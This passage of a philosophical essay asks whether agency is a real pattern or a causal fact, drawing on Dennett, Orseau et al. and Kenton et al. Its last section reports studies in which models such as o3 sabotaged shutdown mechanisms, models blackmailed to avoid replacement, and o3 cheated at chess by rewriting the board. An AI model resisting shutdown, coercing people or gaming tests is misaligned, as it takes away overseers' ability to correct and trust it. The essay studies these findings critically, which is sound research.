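The argument shows that someone could predict every event without knowing every pattern. It is less convincing as support for Dennett's claim that the pattern can be described *only* from the intentional stance. A Martian science might have its own vocabulary that sorts brokers' movements just as well without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects human neuroscience to produce something like this eventually. Dennett accepts that this could happen but regards Churchland's expectation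 as a hunch, and he doubts that people would give up an easy method of prediction for one that was slightly more accurate but far more laborious.

### What makes a pattern real

The reply to Nozick depends on a difference between finding a pattern and making one up. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains this difference in terms of how briefly one can describe some data.

His example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. A program then changes some of the dots at random. One could send the result to somebody else by stating the colour of each dot in turn. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer. One could also send the rule for the bars and then identify the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether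 or not anyone can concoct it". His view differs from the ignorance view because whether a pattern is real doesn't depend on what any observer has noticed.

Dennett made six such pictures, with noise levels that the philosophers Bedau and Humphreys list as 1%, 10%, 25% (twice), 33% and 50%. With an efficient code, identifying the exceptions takes about 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%, plus a few dozen bits for the rule. At 50%, it takes the full 900 bits, so adding the rule makes the message longer than the bit map. The bars are no longer detectable at that level, even though the same program drew them. The pictures with less noise can still be described in fewer bits than the bit map, so a pattern can be imperfect and still be real. This matters for people, who are forgetful and often irrational.

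Giving each picture a name, such as "F", and sending only the name would save little in general, because the system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and most of those names would have to be about 900 bits long. This example shows the problem with the lectern more precisely. A description invented for a single case saves nothing once one counts the information needed to invent it.

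Dennett then applies the idea to the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, which is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, and nothing is hidden, so anybody can predict the next tick perfectly.

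Even so, larger patterns appear, such as a group of five cells called a glider that moves diagonally across the grid and can be destroyed by other groups. People who know about gliders can make quick predictions without checking every cell, though stray debris may prove them wrong. Mathematicians have shown that one could build a working computer from such patterns, using roughly ten trillion cells. If an observer realised that this computer was playing chess against itself, they could predict what it would do by looking for white's best move instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

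This case challenges the ignorance view more than the Martians do. The observer knows the mechanism completely and can check any step, but she still gains enormously by treating the configuration as a chess player. McCarthy had used the Game of Life for a similar purpose. He imagined robots made of cells. Each robot knew the rule and the starting position of its whole world, but could not simulate that world fast enough to catch up with the present, because a robot that could predict its own future could also disobey the prediction. He thought, without claiming a proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to other robots.

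Using brevity as the test raises difficulties. To read a cluster of gliders as "rook takes queen", an observer needs a key that translates cells into chess moves, and with a complicated enough key she could read a game of chess into almost anything. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, on which a system clearly has a pattern only if a short program can interpret it that way. This rules out a key so complicated that it supplies the chess game itself. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) accepts that data contain a pattern if and only if they can be compressed, but argues that data scientists' practice complicates Dennett's interpretation of high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour. Nobody could reconstruct ten trillion cells from "White wants to win". Dennett would reply that people often want an inexact copy that keeps what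 interests them, but then what counts as a good description depends partly on their interests.

Dennett accepts this dependence and concludes that two different accounts of a person's beliefs can both describe real patterns. Suppose Jones and Brown both bet on what a woman called Ella will do. Jones uses a simple account of her beliefs and desires and expects to be wrong fairly often, while Brown uses a different account. Both make money over the years, but they sometimes disagree about important things, including whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs, even if one of them wins that bet. On his view, choosing between the two patterns is a practical matter, but an observer can't choose just any pattern. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, and Dennett says that people have got rich by selling these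 patterns but not by betting on them.

### A giant lookup table

Different internal processes can produce the same pattern of behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used this point to argue against behavioural tests of intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could say in a conversation of limited length. By looking up each reply, it could converse like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

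The same objection applies to goals. A hypothetical table could list a strong chess move in reply to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent. The intentional stance would predict this table's moves as well as it predicts Deep Blue's. But the table never compares one move with another, and many people would say it isn't trying to win.

One reply is that nobody could build such a table. If the opponent has about thirty legal moves each turn, a table covering forty turns needs roughly 10^59 entries, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Dennett similarly argues that when engineers add even a little to what a system has to handle, its internal complexity tends to increase many times over. The brain is small but copes with an almost unlimited range of situations, so he concludes that it must have a compact way of generating its responses. If a system of ordinary size keeps fitting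 the pattern in new situations, that is good evidence that it does not store its answers one by one.

This reply is a strong guide to real systems, but it doesn't settle whether the table would be an agent in principle. Someone who thinks it wouldn't be is unlikely to change their mind just because the table would be too big to fit on Earth.

A defender of the pattern view could accept that the table is an agent, or could attribute the agency to whatever filled it. Filling the table required choosing 10^59 good moves, and the goal of winning explains why it contains those moves. In the same way, a recorded speech expresses the beliefs of the speaker, not the recording. The second answer seems better, but it means that behaviour alone does not show which system has the goal. One also has to ask where the behaviour came from.

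McCarthy has another possible way to exclude the table, because he prefers to define beliefs by a system's state as well as its behaviour. He wants changes in a machine's internal state to correspond, where reasonable, to changes in what it believes. The table's only changing state is its place in the list. That seems like very little on which to base beliefs, but it determines the position on the board, so even this test might not exclude the table.

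### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It compares two kinds of description and leaves out the design stance. A device description gives a rule that takes the system from inputs to outputs, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system acts to achieve it, with occasional mistakes.

Three of Dennett's examples illustrate this view. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are a better explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe. AlphaGo is more clearly an agent. Its policy network can play Go well without searching ahead, by turning each position directly into a move. Describing how it does this takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers,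 whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. The intentional stance can therefore suit even a purely reactive system.

For the calculation, each possible goal and each possible mechanism starts with a prior weight, which reflects how plausible it is before anyone observes the system. Then one asks how probable each of them makes the outputs that the system actually produced. If x stands for the inputs and y for the outputs, the totals are:

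G = the sum, over all goals, of (prior weight of the goal) × (probability of y given x, if the system pursues that goal)

D = the sum, over all mechanisms, of (prior weight of the mechanism) × (probability of y given x, if the system follows that mechanism)

If "agent" and "device" are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives:

P(agent | x, y) = G / (G + D)

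The ratio of G to D gives the odds for "agent". Orseau and colleagues suggest that an ideal observer with unlimited computation would give a mechanism a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. One can weight goals in the same way.

They tested the idea with simpler priors on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it could react only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. These have 24 combinations, and there are about 280 trillion possible rules for responding to them. If it was an agent, it could have one of four goals, each being to reach a particular balloon. The table gives the odds that follow from their results.

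| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | nearly 300 million to one |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | at least 30 million to one |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | about 940 to one |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would have done | Agent | about 98,000 to one |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | Agent | about 700 trillion to one |
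| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 to one |

Two of the published figures for the wall-following run disagree, and the table uses the lower one. The roundabout route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence for classifying the system as an agent than the direct route to the magenta one, partly because the blue balloon was hard to reach. A system can make many mistakes and still be easiest to describe by its goal.

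The result of the run with two balloons depended heavily on which hypotheses the observer considered. Orseau and colleagues used a version of the calculation in which an agent may occasionally change its goal. When they instead assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the calculation favored "device" by about a trillion to one. A better understanding of agents can therefore raise apparent agency as much as a simple mechanism can lower it.

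Orseau and colleagues say that one may be tempted to describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but that it seems to lose its agency when one hears its rule, which is to turn right at a wall. This is a good example of apparent agency falling, but their calculation did not test it. The calculation shows that the rule beats "it wants a balloon", but it did not compare the rule with "it wants to avoid walls", because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals included.

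An observer who gave each of the four directions a one-in-four chance at every step would have predicted the random run better than one using either description. The calculation classified the run as "device" only because it allows no third answer. Still, as with dice, being unpredictable did not make the triangle look like an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in a toy world with hand-picked goals, and they did not check whether people would classify the systems the same way. The simulations show that the method can separate simple cases, but not that it would work on a system with goals nobody had thought to list.

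### How a discovery changes the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how finding a mechanism could lower apparent agency. Suppose an observer can describe a system's goal in 10 bits, while the shortest mechanism she knows takes 30. Both descriptions fit everything she has seen equally well, so the odds depend only on their prior weights, which are 2^−10 for the goal and 2^−30 for the mechanism. The odds in favour of "agent" are therefore 2^20 to one, or about a million to one.

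She then discovers a mechanism that takes only 8 bits and fits just as well. Its weight is 2^−8, four times that of the goal, and the old mechanism's weight is too small to matter. The odds are now four to one in favour of "device". The probability she assigns to "agent" has dropped from over 99.999% to 20%, although the system has done nothing new.

The system's apparent agency fell because she found an easier way to predict it, which takes more than learning how it works. Similarly, the word processor's programmer had a short dictionary rule that predicts every correction, including those that nobody tries to undo. "It wants to get its way" predicts much less. Deep Blue's programmers knew its mechanism, but this gave them no reason to stop using the goal "it wants to win" because they had no easier way to predict its moves.

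A very short rule, such as the Game of Life's three-sentence rule, can take a very long time to run, so length alone does not account for slowness. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider a "speed prior", which penalises a mechanism for the computing time it needs. Suppose the 8-bit mechanism needs a million steps to produce a prediction, and each doubling of the time counts as one extra bit. This adds about 20 bits, for a total of 28. If using the goal takes almost no time, the odds return to about 260,000 to one in favour of "agent", even though the observer knows the short mechanism.

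However, this comparison is biased toward the goal. Working out what an agent would do also takes computation, and the calculation by Orseau and colleagues doesn't penalize the agent hypothesis for it. They warn that if devices are given a speed prior, which penalizes computation time, everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. In the example, this reduces the odds to 256 to one. The odds still favor the agent hypothesis, but their size depends heavily on how the two hypotheses are penalized.

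An ideal reasoner would have weighed every possible mechanism from the start, including the 8-bit one. If computing time does not count, its odds would have been at least four to one in favour of "device" all along. It would learn nothing from the discovery, which was not new evidence about the system's behaviour. The observer's odds of a million to one fell only because she had left that mechanism off her list. On the pattern view, then, a fall in apparent agency happens to limited observers, and its size depends both on which descriptions exist and on which ones they had missed.

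There is also a limit on how strongly the ideal reasoner can favour "agent". The instruction "calculate which action best serves this goal, and do it" is itself a mechanism, as long as the goal and a general-purpose planning program combined. If the planner took 20 bits, a mechanism for a 10-bit goal would never have to be longer than 30 bits, so length alone could never put the odds for "agent" above about a million to one.

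There are two reasons to be cautious about the four-to-one result in this example. First, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and another language could easily reverse a difference of two bits. Second, the goal and the mechanism fit the behaviour equally well, so watching more of the same behaviour would never distinguish them. An observer would have to put the system in circumstances where the two explanations predict different behaviour, which is one reason others prefer to test for agency by intervention.

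Dennett would also interpret the discovery differently from Orseau and colleagues. Suppose the complete record of the system's behaviour takes 900 bits. The 10-bit goal still compresses it greatly, so by Dennett's test the pattern is as real as it was before. Finding a second pattern does not remove the first, just as Brown's success at betting does not make Jones poor. The formula, by contrast, divides a fixed amount of probability between "agent" and "device", so raising one lowers the other. This is reasonable for choosing which description to use but misleading for deciding whether the system has a goal, because everything that pursues goals, including a person, also has a mechanism.

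## The view that agency is a fact about cause and effect

On the causal view, agency depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, a stone of the right size can block a drainpipe just as well as a plug made to fit the pipe, and someone watching only the water would see no difference. But if the pipe had been wider, the plug-maker would have made a bigger plug, whereas the stone would have been the same size. That difference exists whether or not anybody has noticed it.

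In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. They motivate this definition with the example of a stone in a pipe. They argue that the definition improves on the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, which uses only what a system actually does and may therefore classify the stone as an agent. The calculation also works poorly for very simple choices. If a system only ever goes left or right, "it goes right" is already so short that describing the system by a goal would be no shorter.

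### A mouse on ice

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

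An ordinary causal diagram of this has three variables:

choice → position → cheese

The arrows show what affects what, but they would look the same if the mouse always went right out of habit. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a "mechanism variable" for each of the three variables, which describes how that variable is determined. These are the mouse's policy for the choice, how slippery the ice is for the position, and how often the cheese is on each side for the cheese. An experimenter changes either the slipperiness or the cheese frequencies, holds the other fixed, and checks whether the policy changes.

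| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice usually carries the mouse to the wrong side. The experimenter then draws arrows from the ice and from the cheese's usual location to the mouse's policy, the rule that produces its choice. These arrows run from the consequences of the choice back to that rule.

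A further experiment helps identify the goal. The experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese by giving the mouse cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position matters only as a means of getting cheese. Nothing comes after the cheese in the diagram, so there is no further link to cut, and the cheese is a candidate for what the mouse wants for its own sake.

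The experimenter then cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position, so that it lands on a random side whatever it does. If the mouse's policy still follows the cheese, the mouse is responding for some reason other than getting the cheese, like an animal that turns towards a smell by reflex. If the policy no longer follows the cheese, the choice is a decision and the cheese is its goal. The experimenter did not have to assume either at the start.

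The mouse needs an opportunity to learn about each change. Suppose it has learned that the cheese is usually on the right, and the experimenter moves the cheese to the left just once. The mouse will still go right, but this doesn't show that it would never adapt. The experimenter has to keep the cheese mostly on the left over many trials and wait until the mouse's behaviour settles.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, every agent must respond to every change in the best possible way and always choose the same policy when several are equally good, neither of which is true of real mice. The procedure can also merge agents. If a robot and a person share exactly the same goal, it treats all their decisions as belonging to one agent. The proof shows that the definition is precise enough to test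 in ideal conditions, but the procedure is still far from a reliable detector of agents.

### The rewired thermostat

Suppose somebody rewires a heater to cool the room but doesn't change the thermostat. When the room falls to 19.5 °C, the thermostat switches the device on as usual. The room gets colder, so the thermostat leaves it on. In the room described earlier, with 5 °C outside, a device that removed 3,000 watts would push the temperature towards −25 °C if it could keep working in such cold. The thermostat does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

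A thermostat can cope well with an open window and still fail the causal test, which requires a system to change its rule when the effects of its actions change. Opening the window changes the temperature, and the thermostat applies the same rule to the new temperature. A more sophisticated thermostat could run the device it controls for five minutes, detect that the room had become colder, and reverse its rule. It would pass the test for this one change, though few people would credit it with much agency.

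*Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues that shares some researchers with the earlier work, deals with such cases by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. The relevant factors are how quickly and effectively a system adapts, how many changes in its environment it can handle, and how easily it can take on a new goal. The reversing thermostat would do badly on most of these.

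Kenton and colleagues add that if the designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would probably have made a different thermostat. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* is therefore an agent by their definition. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, similarly. After training, the program's policy is frozen and generally will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so they do not usually count the finished program as an agent. They do count the training process, because retraining would produce a different policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

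This explains where the thermostat's purpose came from, but it does not make the thermostat an agent. The designers were already agents and would have adapted anything they made. If soup were thicker, manufacturers would make spoons differently, but a spoon does not pursue a goal. The trained program is a harder case because nobody writes its policy by hand, and it is less obvious which agent, other than the training process, could have supplied the goal.

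*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers an alternative to *Discovering Agents* that leaves out the creation process. The test is whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as those of something solving a decision problem with incomplete information. But this approach is permissive in another way, since even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, with "actions" that affect nothing outside it.

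A program with a frozen policy may still be able to adapt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* adopts a version of the causal definition and excludes the thermostat for the same reason, but says that language models can adapt to a conversation while their parameters stay the same. If a user tells a model that two commands have swapped effects, the model may start using the other command. One could call this either a new policy or the old policy applied to new information.

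### What knowing the mechanism adds

On the causal view, reading a system's code is one of the best ways to find out whether it is an agent, whereas on the ignorance view, reading the code removes the reason for calling it one. The causal test is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects, and someone who knows the mechanism can often tell without an experiment. An engineer can see that the thermostat's rule refers to the temperature but not to what the heater does, so rewiring the heater would not change the rule, and the thermostat fails the test. The word processor's correction feature fails too, because its programmer can see that nothing in it would respond if its corrections stopped having their usual effect.

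Understanding a system better can also reveal goal-directed behaviour that nobody had noticed. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that might push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed solution was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. In the ordinary diagram, changing the user's opinions then doesn't affect the reward, so the system seems to have no incentive to change them.

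But engineers commonly build such models from data on past users. If people reacted to content differently, the data would be different, and so would the model and the recommendations. The system's policy therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way. Someone who knew how the finished system calculates its reward, but not how the engineers built the model, would miss this adaptation.

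The causal view also leads to a different conclusion about Omega, the being that can predict everyone. If Omega could also predict what would happen in circumstances that never arise, it could work out the result of every experiment like those on the mouse, so it would be the observer best able to identify agents.

Even complete knowledge of a mechanism does not settle every case, because it can be unclear what counts as informing a system about a change. One can tell a person that bishops now move like rooks, but to tell Deep Blue, a programmer would have to edit the part of the program that lists the legal moves. This might count as giving Deep Blue new information or as replacing it with a different program. Anyone applying the definition must first decide which.

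### Competent agents and models of the world

A system that adapts when the effects of its actions change presumably carries some information about those effects. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *General agents contain world models*. Their agents receive a goal, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and choose actions to achieve it. If an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to work out approximately how likely each action is to produce each result. Richens and colleagues call this information a world model. Other researchers use the term more loosely, including for video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

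The proof uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose the mouse can return to the middle square after each attempt to go right, and its goal can be met in two ways. Over 100 attempts, it can aim to end up on the right at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The goal is set up so that the mouse's actions reveal which option it is pursuing. If *r* is 50, a competent mouse will choose "more than 50", and if *r* is 90, it will choose "at most 90". A perfect mouse switches when *r* reaches 75, because 75 is the median number of successes when each attempt has a 0.75 chance of succeeding. An observer can therefore estimate how slippery the ice is from the mouse's choices alone.

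An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. Let P be the true probability of a result and n the maximum number of steps in the goals. Let δ be the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so that with δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90% as often. The error in the estimated probability is then at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.065 for goals of up to 101 steps, and about 0.0065 for goals of up to 10,001 steps.

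The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can fully observe them and get from any one to any other, and that the probabilities never change. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), relaxes some of these conditions and extends the result to less general agents. Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a case where one of their assumptions fails. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

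The result does not hold for agents that optimize only for the next step. To reach a square in one move, a mouse needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned the probabilities, and that nobody can recover them from its policy.

The theorem gives the causal view only limited support because, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it shows that the policy contains the information but not that the agent uses it to plan. A giant table like Block's, listing a good action for every goal and every history, would contain a world model in the same sense. Having a world model also does not make a system an agent, since a weather-forecasting program can model the atmosphere without having any goals.

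The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanged environment, whereas the test in *Discovering Agents* changes the environment. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They argue that adapting to these changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. The earlier result is therefore more relevant to whether something is an agent in the causal sense.

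Both results are more informative than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that a successful controller must be a model of whatever it controls. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy must be deterministic. A policy can be deterministic without modeling anything, as with a switch stuck on.

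### Frames of reference

Abel and colleagues pose the main challenge to the causal view. They argue that an agent's boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and its adaptation all depend on a chosen frame of reference. They illustrate the boundary's dependence with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program can be drawn around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is best for it.

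Adaptation raises a similar problem. One observer may count every change in a thermostat's output as adaptation, while another may say it never adapts, because the same reading always produces the same response. Even the thermostat that reverses its rule could be following one longer rule throughout, which is to do whatever last brought the room closer to 20 °C.

On the source of action, Abel and colleagues can quote their opponents. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables are in the diagram. They illustrate this with a thermometer, its blueprint and whether its readings are correct:

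| Variables in the diagram | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They find all three reasonable. The second diagram omits the blueprint, so the designer's decision shows up at the thermometer instead. MacDermott and colleagues give a similar example of a man who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a diagram that includes only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

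The argument about goals is weaker against the causal view. Abel and colleagues rely on the fact that any behaviour is consistent with a system that finds every outcome equally good. But such a system has no reason to change its policy when its actions start to have different effects. If a mouse reliably follows the cheese from side to side, and stops once its choices make no difference, indifference is a poor explanation. This reply requires a further assumption, which *Discovering Agents* makes, that an indifferent system would not switch policies for no reason. Intervention therefore rules out many trivial goals, but only if the observer accepts that assumption.

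### Whether a frame is a form of ignorance

The causal view differs from the ignorance view because the choice of frame depends on more than how much an observer knows. Two engineers could know everything about the rewired thermostat, including its history, and still reach different conclusions. If one draws the boundary around the device and the other includes the design team, only the second finds an agent. More information would not remove this difference, and each engineer can work out what the other will conclude.

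Speed is relative in the same way. A passenger who walks forwards at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct. But a householder who expects the thermostat to adapt to the rewiring is wrong even within her own frame, and she will discover the mistake when the thermostat fails to keep the house warm on a cold night.

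Changes of frame may still explain why agency sometimes seems to disappear under close study. Suppose a scientist describes Dennett's stockbroker only in terms of nerve signals and finger movements. "Places an order" is not one of her variables, so his decision does not appear in her diagram. She may conclude that understanding him has removed his agency, but she has only stopped using the variables that would reveal it, and has not shown that he would have bought the shares at any price.

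Observers' assumptions can also affect which frame they choose. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that methods that model agents from outside, including the one in *Discovering Agents*, may give interpretations that vary with how much agency the observer assumes. This is a good reason to use such methods carefully, but it does not show that the system's responses to intervention vary with those assumptions.

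A more radical objection is that cause and effect are themselves relative to observers. Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, discusses the view that agents divide the world into causes and effects according to the limits on what they can know, including a strong bias in time. This view connects frames with ignorance, but reading a system's code does not remove a person's bias in time, so this kind of ignorance does not separate the user of a word processor from its programmer. The version that Evans takes from the philosopher Jenann Ismael also includes a structure of possibilities that is the same in every frame.

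### Better and worse frames

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible, and mention predictive or explanatory power as a possibility. People can be free to choose between several frames even if some frames are better than others. Kenton and colleagues recommend using only variables that one knows how to measure and change, and whose values do not logically exclude each other. One of Abel and colleagues' examples is a rock with the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. On any ordinary choice of such variables, the rock does not have this goal, because it would do nothing differently if observers became harder to convince.

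A stricter standard is causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple model faithfully captures a more detailed one. Roughly, making a change in the detailed model and then summarising the result should give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the simple model. A model in which a boulder wants to reach the valley floor fails this test because it predicts that the boulder will go around a hollow in its path, whereas the detailed physics predicts that it will get stuck.

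*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies this standard to groups. It treats a group as a single agent when the group's behavior can be predicted by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed, and it uses causal abstraction to measure how much collective agency different voting mechanisms produce. This approach combines the pattern view with the causal view, because the simple model of the group has to both predict well and be faithful to the underlying causes.

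Such standards rule out the worst frames but can leave several good ones, and the best choice among them depends on what someone wants to know. A homeowner whose rewired heater is freezing the house needs a frame that contains only the device, because the designers are not there to fix it. Someone who wants to predict next year's thermostats should include the designers. Once either of them has chosen a frame, whether it contains an agent depends on what would happen under intervention, so the correct answer stays the same even if learning more leads them to correct a mistake.

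## What close study of AI systems did to their apparent agency

On the ignorance view, studying a system more closely should only lower its apparent agency, while on the pattern and causal views it could raise or lower it. AI systems make good test cases because they often surprise people, and researchers can then change the systems' instructions, read the reasoning the systems write out as they work, or alter their internal activity and see what happens.

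### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They reported that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. o3 sometimes did this even when instructed beforehand to allow a shutdown. One obvious explanation is that the models wanted to survive.

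Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of their company's models, in a similar setting. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
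| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the maths task is finished | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including a model's attempt to save its work first, so the low figure in the first row does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In the last three versions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time.

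The researchers concluded that the instructions were unclear because the user had asked the model both to solve the maths problems and to accept a shutdown, without saying which mattered more. Gemini may also have been confused by the shutdown message itself. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge.

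Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a drive to survive. They too thought the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. But they had found that some models still resisted shutdown when told to put it before all other instructions. They also argued that some prompt can remove almost any behaviour, so finding one does not explain why the behaviour occurred. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions and agreed that they worked less well than DeepMind's.

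*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates this issue from the question of whether future systems would resist when the consequences were catastrophic.

The follow-up made it less plausible that the models wanted to survive, but they still appeared to have a goal. In the last version in the table, which resembles the experiments on the mouse and the cheese, the model stopped resisting shutdown once shutdown no longer prevented it from finishing its task. This suggests that it had resisted in order to finish the task, which is goal-directed behaviour on the causal view.

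People still disagree about how reassuring this is. The DeepMind researchers see a risk of accidents caused by ambiguous instructions, rather than a model pursuing its own agenda. Critics reply that AI safety researchers have always worried about this kind of reasoning, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. Adding a sentence to the instructions may solve the problem if people can reliably set a model's goals and limits in plain words, but it may not if training gives the model goals that persist regardless of its instructions.

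In a less reassuring case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested models in a fictional office scenario. Most resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even though nobody had given them an explicit goal. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the fictional company's interests, or suspicion of the scenario.

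### Scheming and the ape-language studies

AI researchers say a system is "scheming" when it secretly and strategically pursues goals that people do not want it to have. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and some researchers thought apes were close to mastering language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs long and only repeated a request for an orange.

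Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the evidence for scheming. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him that it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. Researchers studying cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as "hacking" because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have just played badly.

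Many experiments also lack a suitable comparison. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, is then told that another is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would find this sinister, but Summerfield and colleagues argue that some shutdown studies have the same structure, and that their results are alarming mainly because of the story around them. They also compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor playing a gangster on stage, whose performance is weak evidence of what the actor would do elsewhere.

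These criticisms lower apparent agency by showing that the evidence for it was weak. Summerfield and colleagues did not examine how any of the models work, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future. They also accept some of the evidence, including that o3 often cheated at chess. It tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games.

The comparison with Nim also shows how much agency can remain after a more impressive ability is ruled out. Terrace gave good reason to doubt that Nim could form sentences, but Nim still wanted an orange and kept signing until he got one. Similarly, a model that follows a user's instruction to win at all costs may not be scheming, because the goal came from the user, but it could still be pursuing that goal.

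### Choosing a rhyme in advance

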